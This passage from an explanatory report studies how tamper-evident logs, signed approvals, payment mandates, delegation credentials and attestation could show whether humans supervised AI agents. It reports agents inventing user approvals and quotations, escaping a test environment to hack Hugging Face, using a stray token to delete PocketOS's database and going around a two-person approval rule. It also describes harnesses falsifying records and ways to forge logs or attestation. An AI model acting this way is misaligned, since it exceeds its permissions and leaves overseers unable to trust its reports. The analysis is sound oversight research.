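| 3 | 10:15, agent publishes the post | 7f0 | c93 |

Suppose nobody approved the draft, and the owner later wants it to look as if the mechanic did.

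1. The owner changes entry 2 to "10:09, mechanic approves the draft".
2. Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 now gets e58. The log still lists 7f0, so the edit is obvious.
3. The owner replaces 7f0 with e58 in entry 2. Entry 3 still lists 7f0 as the hash before it, so the chain breaks there instead.
4. The owner updates entry 3 as well and recomputes its hash, which becomes 1d6. The whole chain now checks out.
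5. A customer who wrote down c93 on the day of the post can see that the log now ends in 1d6, so someone must have changed it.

The hash the customer wrote down is a checkpoint, and it protects every entry up to that point. Without a checkpoint, the owner can rebuild the entire log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, acknowledges this weakness in its own chain and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts only additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes putting checkpoints on a blockchain, though it says a trusted timestamping service might also work.

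A checkpoint is also needed to detect entries missing from the end of the log. If the owner deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but for the latest entries this is true only if someone other than the owner knows the last hash. A checkpoint made on Saturday doesn't help detect an edit the owner made on Friday night, because it was computed from the edited log.

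### False entries and missing ones

Even with a checkpoint, a hash chain protects false records as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false ones. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

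Records can be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another harness in the study, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models, this or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

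Reading records carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, so a flag raised the odds of an alteration about tenfold, but the absence of one only cut them roughly in half. Panels of three people did worse, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

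A second record, which the harness could not write to, worked far better. A separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent started and the files it changed. The harness had left out anything that appeared only in this log, and had made up or changed anything that appeared only in its own record. In 84 runs with rules the researchers had fixed in advance, comparing the two records found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls also matched the second log exactly, so a provider can confirm what was sent and received even when the operator controls everything else.

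The method is weakest at checking supervision. The second log can show that the model received a user message, but not that a human typed it. The check for made-up entries skips prompts that the harness writes, because nothing outside the harness can confirm them. In another test, one of the fabrications the check missed was in a user prompt. If a harness inserted "The owner approves", both logs would contain the message and match.

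Catching this requires a record from the human's side. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm says that a person approves every external email. Its agent's chat window logs a confirmation for an email to a press address, but the separate server where staff grant permissions has no permission for that email. The firm's policy requires one, so the confirmation isn't enough. The records show that the required approval was missing, but not whether the employee wanted to send the email.

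Zhao also proves that an auditor cannot confirm such a claim from the audited party's own records. For any history in which every action had approval, there is another in which one unapproved action happened and the audited party left it out of the records. The records are identical in both cases, so an auditor has no reliable way to tell which history occurred.

### Records that the agent writes

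A harness mostly copies messages into its transcript automatically. Agents also write notes, progress reports and descriptions of code changes, which people may later treat as records. If the shop's agent writes "approved by the owner" in a project file, a hash chain can show that the agent wrote those words at 10:09 and that nobody has changed them. But the owner's approval is still only the agent's claim, and that claim has the same likelihood ratio as it would in a chat. The file of invented user decisions that Transluce found would have passed any such check for tampering.

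It's easy to mistake this kind of entry for independent evidence. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine agents' records and label the evidence for their own conclusions. The models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. A log would be more useful if it marked who wrote each entry and if the agent couldn't write approval entries.

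Standards bodies are still working on what agents' logs should contain. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force requires tamper-evident records of agents' actions, but a log with only the minimum fields could show that an agent sent an email while omitting details such as the recipient. None of the drafts that Zhao examined specifies which records would settle a particular claim, and neither does the EU AI Act's logging rule.

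### Privacy, cost and retention

Detailed logs can expose a lot about the people an agent works for. Anthropic says Claude Code's transcripts are in plain text and include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and pasted text. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, which governments or companies could abuse.

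But investigators can often answer questions about supervision without a full transcript. In the matplotlib case, a list of when each message arrived and whether it came from a human would show whether anyone had written to the agent just before the attack. If someone had, an investigator could ask for that one message and check it against its hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries, and keeping the full text under stricter access controls. aiAuthZ can make old contents permanently unreadable without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only hashes of the contents. Short approvals need random text added before hashing, because otherwise someone could easily identify a message like "yes" by hashing likely words and comparing the results.

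Storing an agent's logs costs little compared with running the agent. justinhuangcode estimates that a medium-length OpenClaw session sends about 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that providers charge for) at each wake-up, which costs $0.15, or $7.20 a day with a wake-up every half hour. At roughly four characters per token, storing all that text would take about 10 megabytes a day. The second log in Dai and colleagues' study needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but their version was 2.78 times the size because it kept repeated copies of some files.

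Detailed logs take time and expertise to analyse. Willison had an AI agent do most of this analysis, but he published the log entries it found, so his readers didn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

It is harder to decide how long to keep logs, because deleting them protects privacy but investigators may need them later. Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days by default. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to outlast the agent by a long time, since harm can take a while to appear. One compromise is to keep times, senders, approvals and hashes for years, and to delete the full text after a month or so unless someone reports a problem. That would have been long enough in the matplotlib case, where Shambaugh began writing about the attack the same day. But he didn't know who the operator was or which companies' models the agent had used, so he couldn't ask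 anyone to preserve the messages.

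## What signed approvals and attestation add

If the bicycle shop's harness records that the mechanic clicked "approve" at 10:12, anyone relying on that entry has to trust the software that wrote it and the owner who keeps it. A signed approval requires less trust, because the mechanic produces it with a secret that neither the agent nor the harness has.

### Signing one exact draft

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The mechanic keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the shop publishes the public key, which lets anyone check them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. In the shop, it might work like this:

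1. The agent finishes a draft and sends it to an approval app on the mechanic's phone.
2. The app displays the draft and computes a hash of the text on the screen.
3. The mechanic presses "approve" and unlocks the private key with a fingerprint. The app signs a short record containing the hash, the action ("publish on the shop's website"), the time and a number that it never uses again, so that nobody can reuse the approval.
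4. The publishing tool hashes whatever text the agent sends it and publishes the text only if a valid signature covers that hash.
5. Anyone with the post, the signed record and the public key can repeat the check a year later.

The app has to be ordinary software that the agent can't influence. Otherwise, the agent could show the mechanic one draft and get a signature on another. The private key also has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can read every file on its owner's computer could use a key stored there to approve its own work.

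Suppose the mechanic signs an approval at 10:12 for a draft about winter tyres, whose hash is 4b2. The agent then decides that the ending is weak and adds a sentence accusing a rival shop of selling dangerous tyres, which changes the hash to 9d7. If the publishing tool checks signatures, it rejects the post. If nobody checks until the rival complains, the signature still shows that the mechanic approved the earlier draft, not the published version. The agent might honestly answer "the mechanic approved it", and a log entry containing only the word "approved" would seem to support that.

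Correcting a comma would also have changed the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that the change mattered. Checking that requires a copy of the approved text. The time in the record is only as reliable as the phone's clock. After the complaint, the owner could persuade the mechanic to sign the second version with the clock set back to Friday morning, unless an outside timestamping service had to countersign each approval. If the owner set up the mechanic's key and kept a copy, the owner could sign as the mechanic.

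A missing signature is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because it shows only that no approval passed through the app. The mechanic might have shouted "fine, post it" across the workshop, and the owner might then have published the draft by hand. Suppose people approve 30% of posts and 60% of those approvals go through the app. A signature is then 2.5 times as likely to be missing if nobody approved the post as if somebody did, and its absence lowers the chance that someone approved the post from 30% to about 15%.

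### Purchases with and without the buyer present

Signed approvals are most developed in payments, where banks and merchants already dispute who authorised what. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls them mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs the contents of the shopping cart. A checkout mandate then shows the merchant that the agent may buy those goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed cart, so the agent can't use approval for one cart to buy another.

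AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the screen where the user approves a purchase to run on fixed code, without a language model. The merchant's signature must also include randomness, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a cart from its hash, just as they could with a short approval.

Under the protocol, if the user is present, they see the finished cart and approve it. Otherwise, the user signs an "open" mandate in advance that specifies limits and the agent's own key. The agent later assembles a cart and signs a "closed" mandate for it with that key. The merchant receives both mandates and checks that the purchase falls within the limits. This shows fairly precisely whether the user approved this purchase or only a range of possible purchases, which an agent's claim that "my user approved this" leaves vague.

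In March 2026, Mastercard launched a similar scheme called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work with AP2. Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, a copy of the project's description, gives one example instruction that leaves the agent nothing to decide, "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99", and another that leaves it a lot to decide, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". If the agent followed the second instruction by spending $299 on a child's racket, the mandate would prove that the purchase was within the limits, and the buyer would have to argue that any sensible person would have known to buy an adult's racket.

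Mastercard's chief digital officer makes a stronger claim for purchases with a human present. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Verifiable Intent confirms that the buyer was there, agreed to what was in the cart and allowed the payment. Verifiable Intent can confirm that somebody used the consumer's credential to approve a particular cart, but a teenager with a parent's unlocked phone might produce the same proof, depending on how the device checks who is holding it.

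Who holds the key also matters in AP2. A merchant can check a mandate against the user's own credential or against a list of trusted agent providers. If it uses the list, the merchant seems to rely on the agent's provider to vouch for the user's approval. The specification also lets one company fill all five roles in a purchase, including supplying the agent and running the approval screen. If a buyer accused that company's agent of inventing an approval, much of the evidence against the buyer would come from the company itself.

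The AP2 specification leaves out how the agent works out what the user wants before it drafts a mandate. If a user asks for "a cheap flight on Friday", the agent might draft limits that allow any flight that week. If the user signs without reading them, the mandate records the agent's misunderstanding as the user's wish. AP2 also leaves out how long companies must keep mandates, how to retrieve them in a dispute, and how an agent could pass its authority to other agents when it hands them work.

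Another difficulty with standing instructions is that someone has to track what the agent has spent. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to reuse an open mandate unless a merchant has rejected the first attempt. But a merchant sees only its own sales and can't tell whether the agent has already spent the $300 elsewhere. EMVCo, a standards body owned by six card networks including Visa and Mastercard, published a draft framework for this problem in September 2026. Its proposed "Intent Services" would keep a shared record of what a consumer authorised, which merchants and banks could check before, during and after a purchase. This would help with recurring purchases and budgets that run over several weeks.

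These designs were still unsettled in late 2026. EMVCo accepted comments on its draft until 30 September, and Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft creates no new requirements. EMVCo says it may also consider a marker for transactions involving an agent, so apparently no common marker existed yet. Google and Mastercard have given their designs to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* project, whose working groups are still developing specifications from them. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how to use mandates in Google's wider shopping protocol, activates them only if the merchant and the agent's platform both declare support.

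Consumers may not want more autonomous agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of surveyed consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments.

### Credentials that name the person behind an agent

A mandate covers a purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general credential for other kinds of work. It builds on OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, records that the user has authorised the agent to do certain things. A website could check all three before letting the agent in.

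Since 2020, an OAuth extension from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has let a token name both a user and the software acting for that user. Drafts submitted to the IETF would adapt this to AI agents, and a NIST project proposed in February 2026 would test how well existing identity standards work for agents. But in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, describes it as unresolved how anyone dealing with an agent can confirm that it is authorised to act, and for whom.

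A delegation credential would have helped most with finding the operator, which Shambaugh found the hardest part of the matplotlib case. If GitHub had required one from MJ Rathbun, and a trustworthy company had checked the operator's identity before issuing it, a single request could have produced a name. The key that Shambaugh asked the operator for would have shown only that whoever provided it controlled one of the agent's accounts. A credential wouldn't have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, though, because "may post on GitHub for this person" covers both friendly and hostile comments.

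Narrow permissions can prevent some disputes. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts how the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he was charged a $200 cancellation fee. A credential that allowed searching but not booking would have prevented this if the restaurant's booking system had checked it.

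Yeh's case also shows why somebody has to translate what people say into permissions software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest turning permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can inspect. "Find me a table" is easy to translate, but "deal with my dinner plans" is harder because it could reasonably include booking a table. A signature on the resulting rule is good evidence of what the user meant only if the user understood the rule.

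### Proving which software ran

Hardware attestation answers a different question, namely what was running when the agent acted. It works roughly as follows:

1. When a protected program starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. Someone who wants proof sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement and that number with a key tied to the chip, and returns the result.
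4. The person asking checks the signature with the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the hash of software they have examined.

The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old proof. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell data-centre chips that support attestation. Apple uses it for some of its AI services, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published.

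For an agent, the measurement could cover the harness and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The system prompt and persona file change more often, so the harness would have to hash them separately each time it loads them and include the hashes in its signed statements. After the "white genocide" episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but outsiders still have to trust that a published prompt is the one in use. An attested harness could prove that it is, and could also have shown on Thursday that the prompt had changed since Wednesday.

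Many agents would need more than one attestation. MJ Rathbun's harness ran on the operator's virtual machine, while its models ran on several companies' servers. An attestation of the harness would show where it sent its requests, if the measured code fixed the destination, but not which model answered them. Each company would have to attest the part that ran on its own servers.

Attestation also doesn't show what anyone said to the agent after it started. An attested harness could sign every message it receives, which would make the log much harder to fake than one the operator writes. But the operator could still influence the agent by posting "someone ought to call this maintainer out" on GitHub from a second account, which the agent would read as a stranger's comment. They could also write the attack with a different model and publish it from the agent's account by hand. To prevent this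 second workaround, the account would have to accept only posts signed with a key that never leaves the attested harness.

The person with the most to hide about an agent's supervision may also own the machine it runs on. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract the keys Intel's chips use for attestation. With those keys, they could forge proofs. The attack requires some skill and physical access to the server. A customer of a large cloud company would find that access hard to get, but someone running an agent on hardware at home already has it.

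### How closely people check what they approve

A signature proves that somebody used a key, but it doesn't prove that the mechanic read the post. Two studies from 2026 provide some evidence about how people behave when they review an agent's work.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as a trace. In the first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of them,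 the agent had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the actual one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of summarising the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

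The third study tested a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence for each. Participants judged whether eight answers were right, using the ordinary trace for four and the new interface for the other four. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the trace. The study had only 12 participants, so the true difference in confidence could be much smaller or larger.

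A rough calculation from the published averages implies that participants using the ordinary trace accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones. They were therefore twice as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of 2. With the new interface, they accepted all 24 correct answers and again 11 of the wrong ones, for a ratio of about 2.2. A signature that matches a post's hash is almost conclusive evidence of which text the mechanic approved, but it doesn't show whether that text is right. People can easily mistake the strength of the signature for the strength of the review.

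*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely where reviews fail. In the main study, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the code was correct, some had a defect that the visible checks caught, and some had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

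Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of the checks couldn't have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show that, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

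The mechanic could fail in the same way. They might check the spelling, opening hours and booking link, then sign a post that misstates the legal tread depth. They would truthfully say they had read it, and even a recording of them reading the draft wouldn't show whether they had checked the tread depth.

Experience helped somewhat. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. A recent visible failure may also have helped. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that the second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern is real, reviewers are least careful after a long run of good work, which is common with agents that usually work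 well.

These results don't measure how often people miss problems at work. The researchers planted the defects, some tasks were far harder than others, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. A shop owner whose name is on the website might check more carefully. But participants had nothing else to do and knew someone was watching, and neither is usually true of a mechanic with a queue of customers.

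An approval system could collect better evidence of review than a signature alone. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks where they recognised the problem and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If a log shows that the mechanic signed an 800-word post four seconds after it appeared, they almost certainly hadn't read it. A ten-minute gap would be weaker evidence that they had, because they might have been doing something else. The owner could also occasionally include a draft with a planted mistake and count how many the mechanic catches, as airport scanners show staff images of weapons that aren't in the bag. That would give the shop its own likelihood ratio for the mechanic's approvals.

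Requiring more signatures would probably make each one weaker evidence that a person had reviewed the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of confirmation fatigue, as Willison does, and add that long use of AI systems erodes the skills needed for oversight. The evidence for skill loss comes largely from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use. The fatigue claim is consistent with the habits of experienced Claude Code users, who often turn off approval requests. A shop that wants its signatures to show real review should require them for posts that name other people or quote prices, and let the agent fix typos by itself.

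### Which disputes would end

Each tool could settle a narrow dispute, after which people would often argue about something else.

| Dispute | What could settle it | What people could still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Did the mechanic approve this exact post? | A signature on the post's hash | Whether the mechanic read and understood it |
| Did the buyer allow this purchase? | A payment mandate | Whether the limits matched what the buyer wanted |
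| Whose agent is it? | A delegation credential from someone who checked the person's identity | Whether another person was using it |
| Was the agent running the published prompt? | Attestation that covers the prompt | What people told the agent afterwards |
| Did the operator order the attack? | An order in an authenticated log would prove it | If there is none, whether the order came by another route |

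The tools are strongest against false claims of approval. The agent that invented sixteen of its user's choices could not have produced sixteen signatures, and anyone reading its file would have seen that they were missing. Fable 5.1's invented quotation about deletions would also have failed if the system that deletes computing jobs had required a signature. In both cases, other people would not have had to rely on the agent's word, so it would have mattered little whether the agent was confused or dishonest.

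Signed approvals help much less against a false claim that an agent acted independently. Suppose MJ Rathbun's operator had signed a standing permission to respond without asking, matching the instruction they say they gave the agent. The signature would prove something the operator already admits. An operator who had also ordered the attack would not have signed that order, so the public record would look the same whether or not they had ordered it.

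Buyers and agent companies also have a reason to produce a valid mandate for a payment, because a merchant or bank can refuse a purchase without one and could lose money by accepting it. Most agents' work lacks this incentive. A blog host, for example, loses little by publishing an unsigned post, so an operator who wants to stay hidden has no need to sign anything.

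## Who is responsible when the record is silent

An operator who signs nothing and keeps no log may still have to pay for what an agent does. Courts often order a company to compensate someone without determining who in the company made the decision. So Shambaugh's view that it matters little who chose to attack him has good legal support on compensation but less on punishment. It also doesn't help anyone find out what went wrong.

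### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after the trip, so the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took his case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

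Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, whose response is reprinted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages in February 2024.

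The tribunal apparently decided the case without any evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* lists five things Moffatt had to establish, including that Air Canada had been negligent. The airline lost partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal didn't hold that a company must pay for every mistake its software makes, and a company with proof of careful checking would have had a better defence.

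The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt also knew whom to sue, which Shambaugh didn't.

### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. On 25 September 2026, an interviewer in Austin asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson said he would resist the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own", and he said "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*).

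He also said that companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the audit trails showed that in many cases the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". Johnson (2026) writes the opposite in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that no human at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading developer even suggested that its agents hack anyone. Both were discussing a series of incidents, including a July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped from a test environment.

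The two claims may be compatible. If staff told an agent to complete a hacking exercise and it broke into a real company to do so, they instructed it to hack something, but not that company. A hammer is a poor comparison for such a case, because the agent would have chosen its own target. If agents are merely tools, it shouldn't matter much whether the audit trails contain an order, yet Ferguson relied on them.

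No rule, statute or court ruling backs his remarks, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The FTC's announcement of a proposed AI policy statement concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' answers for ideological ends, which is a different problem.

Ferguson had earlier taken a narrower view of liability, when he dissented from the FTC's 2024 action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. His dissent traces supplier liability to a Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that put false wool labels on its goods and sold them to shops that knew the labels were false. According to Brinsa, Ferguson thought that a company selling a tool with lawful uses should answer for a customer's deception only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do.

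Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He expects companies to need logs that cannot be altered, showing who authorised each task and with what permissions and limits. He infers this from Ferguson's praise for audit trails, but the FTC has not required such logs.

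### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. Brinsa and bubbles.town, a news aggregator, describe what happened:

1. The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential failed.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
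3. It looked for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file.
4. Someone had created that token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data.
5. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. When someone asked it to explain, it wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* is more careful and warns that some of the details came from the chatbot itself. It adds that the company eventually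 recovered its data.

The agent does seem to have broken its written rules, so "rogue" isn't entirely wrong. But a token that worked only for web domains would have stopped this deletion whether or not the agent followed those rules. A reader who knows only about the confession would conclude that PocketOS needed a model that follows rules more reliably.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. That puts the focus on the access the agent had, but PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could read it. Crane said the company hadn't realised what the token allowed.

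Access was the problem in many other cases besides PocketOS. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents and found that what people could see, stop or undo depended heavily on how the agent was deployed, not only on the model. In one example, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, got around a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

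PocketOS was both the deployer and the main victim, so holding the deployer responsible only partly answers the question. Its customers could reasonably complain to PocketOS, which would then want to know how much of the loss it could recover from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic.

### Where the degree of supervision still matters

Dividing a loss like that requires knowing who controlled what. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who decides whether the software asks for confirmation, from the deployer, who grants access, and the user, who makes the request. One company can have more than one of these roles. Contracts could set out in advance how to divide a loss. But when Vogel and her organisation put executives through a simulated crisis, the vendor contracts didn't specify who was responsible for an agent's error, and the audit trails lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what the agent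 had done.

Criminal law depends more directly on what people intended. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that AI agents are testing hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the Hugging Face case would read like an indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he still wouldn't bring a charge under the current law.

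The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that the first developer whose agent hacked someone could claim not to have known this was possible, but that after several incidents nobody can. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Under a recklessness standard, prosecutors would no longer need to prove that someone ordered the agent to hack, but they would need to know what supervision it had.

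Civil courts can act on less proof than criminal courts. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under California's computer-access law, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

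Supervision can affect the size of a penalty. Suppose the bicycle shop's agent publishes the false claim that a rival sells dangerous tyres. An owner who carelessly let the agent publish unchecked might owe the rival compensation. But American courts generally award punitive damages over a matter of public concern only with proof that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That standard would cover an owner who ordered the accusation knowing it was false, but probably not one who had never heard of it.

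Whether the owner gave the order could also decide who pays. Liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended, so an insurer might pay if the owner was careless but refuse if the owner gave the order. The rival might then prefer to sue for carelessness, because the insurer has more money than a bicycle shop. Neither the owner nor the rival would have much reason to look for evidence of the order.

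When an agent invents something, people have the opposite incentive, which is to overstate their involvement. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that American patent law recognises only humans as inventors. An inventor must also have conceived the invention. If the mechanic thinks of a new tyre lever and the agent only draws it, the mechanic can apply for a patent. If the agent came up with the design by itself, possibly nobody can, so the mechanic has a financial reason to claim the idea.

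Safety researchers need to know how an agent was supervised even when there is no lawsuit. MJ Rathbun's operator may have ordered the attack, in which case the model complied with a request to harass someone. If nobody ordered it, the model started harassing someone without being asked, which developers would have to test for differently. Incident collections are a poor guide to which is more common. Wang, Zhu and colleagues could sort their cases only into low and high autonomy, because the reports rarely described approval requirements consistently enough for finer categories.

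### What the law requires people to record

The EU AI Act requires logs and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
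| 14 | The provider | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | The provider | It keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

The Act therefore requires human oversight and logs, but it doesn't generally require companies to log that oversight. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. For most other high-risk systems, a company could keep every log that Article 12 requires and still be unable to show who approved a decision.

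The duties for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A private person running an agent like MJ Rathbun probably wouldn't have these duties, because writing code and blog posts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". The bicycle shop's blog isn't high-risk either. But if the owner used an agent to screen applicants for a mechanic's job, the shop would have to comply with Article 26.

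The United States has no comparable general duty to log what agents do. In California, companies cannot avoid civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously, as Vogel notes. But they can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else shares the blame, all of which may depend on how humans supervised the agent.

Hawley has also planned a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In early December, House Democrats wanted new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing ones (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

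How long people must keep records matters as much as what they record. Vogel cites a security firm's count of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, which took a median of 70 days to discover. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in at least half of these incidents, unless someone had asked it to keep the data.

### The agent's statement in court

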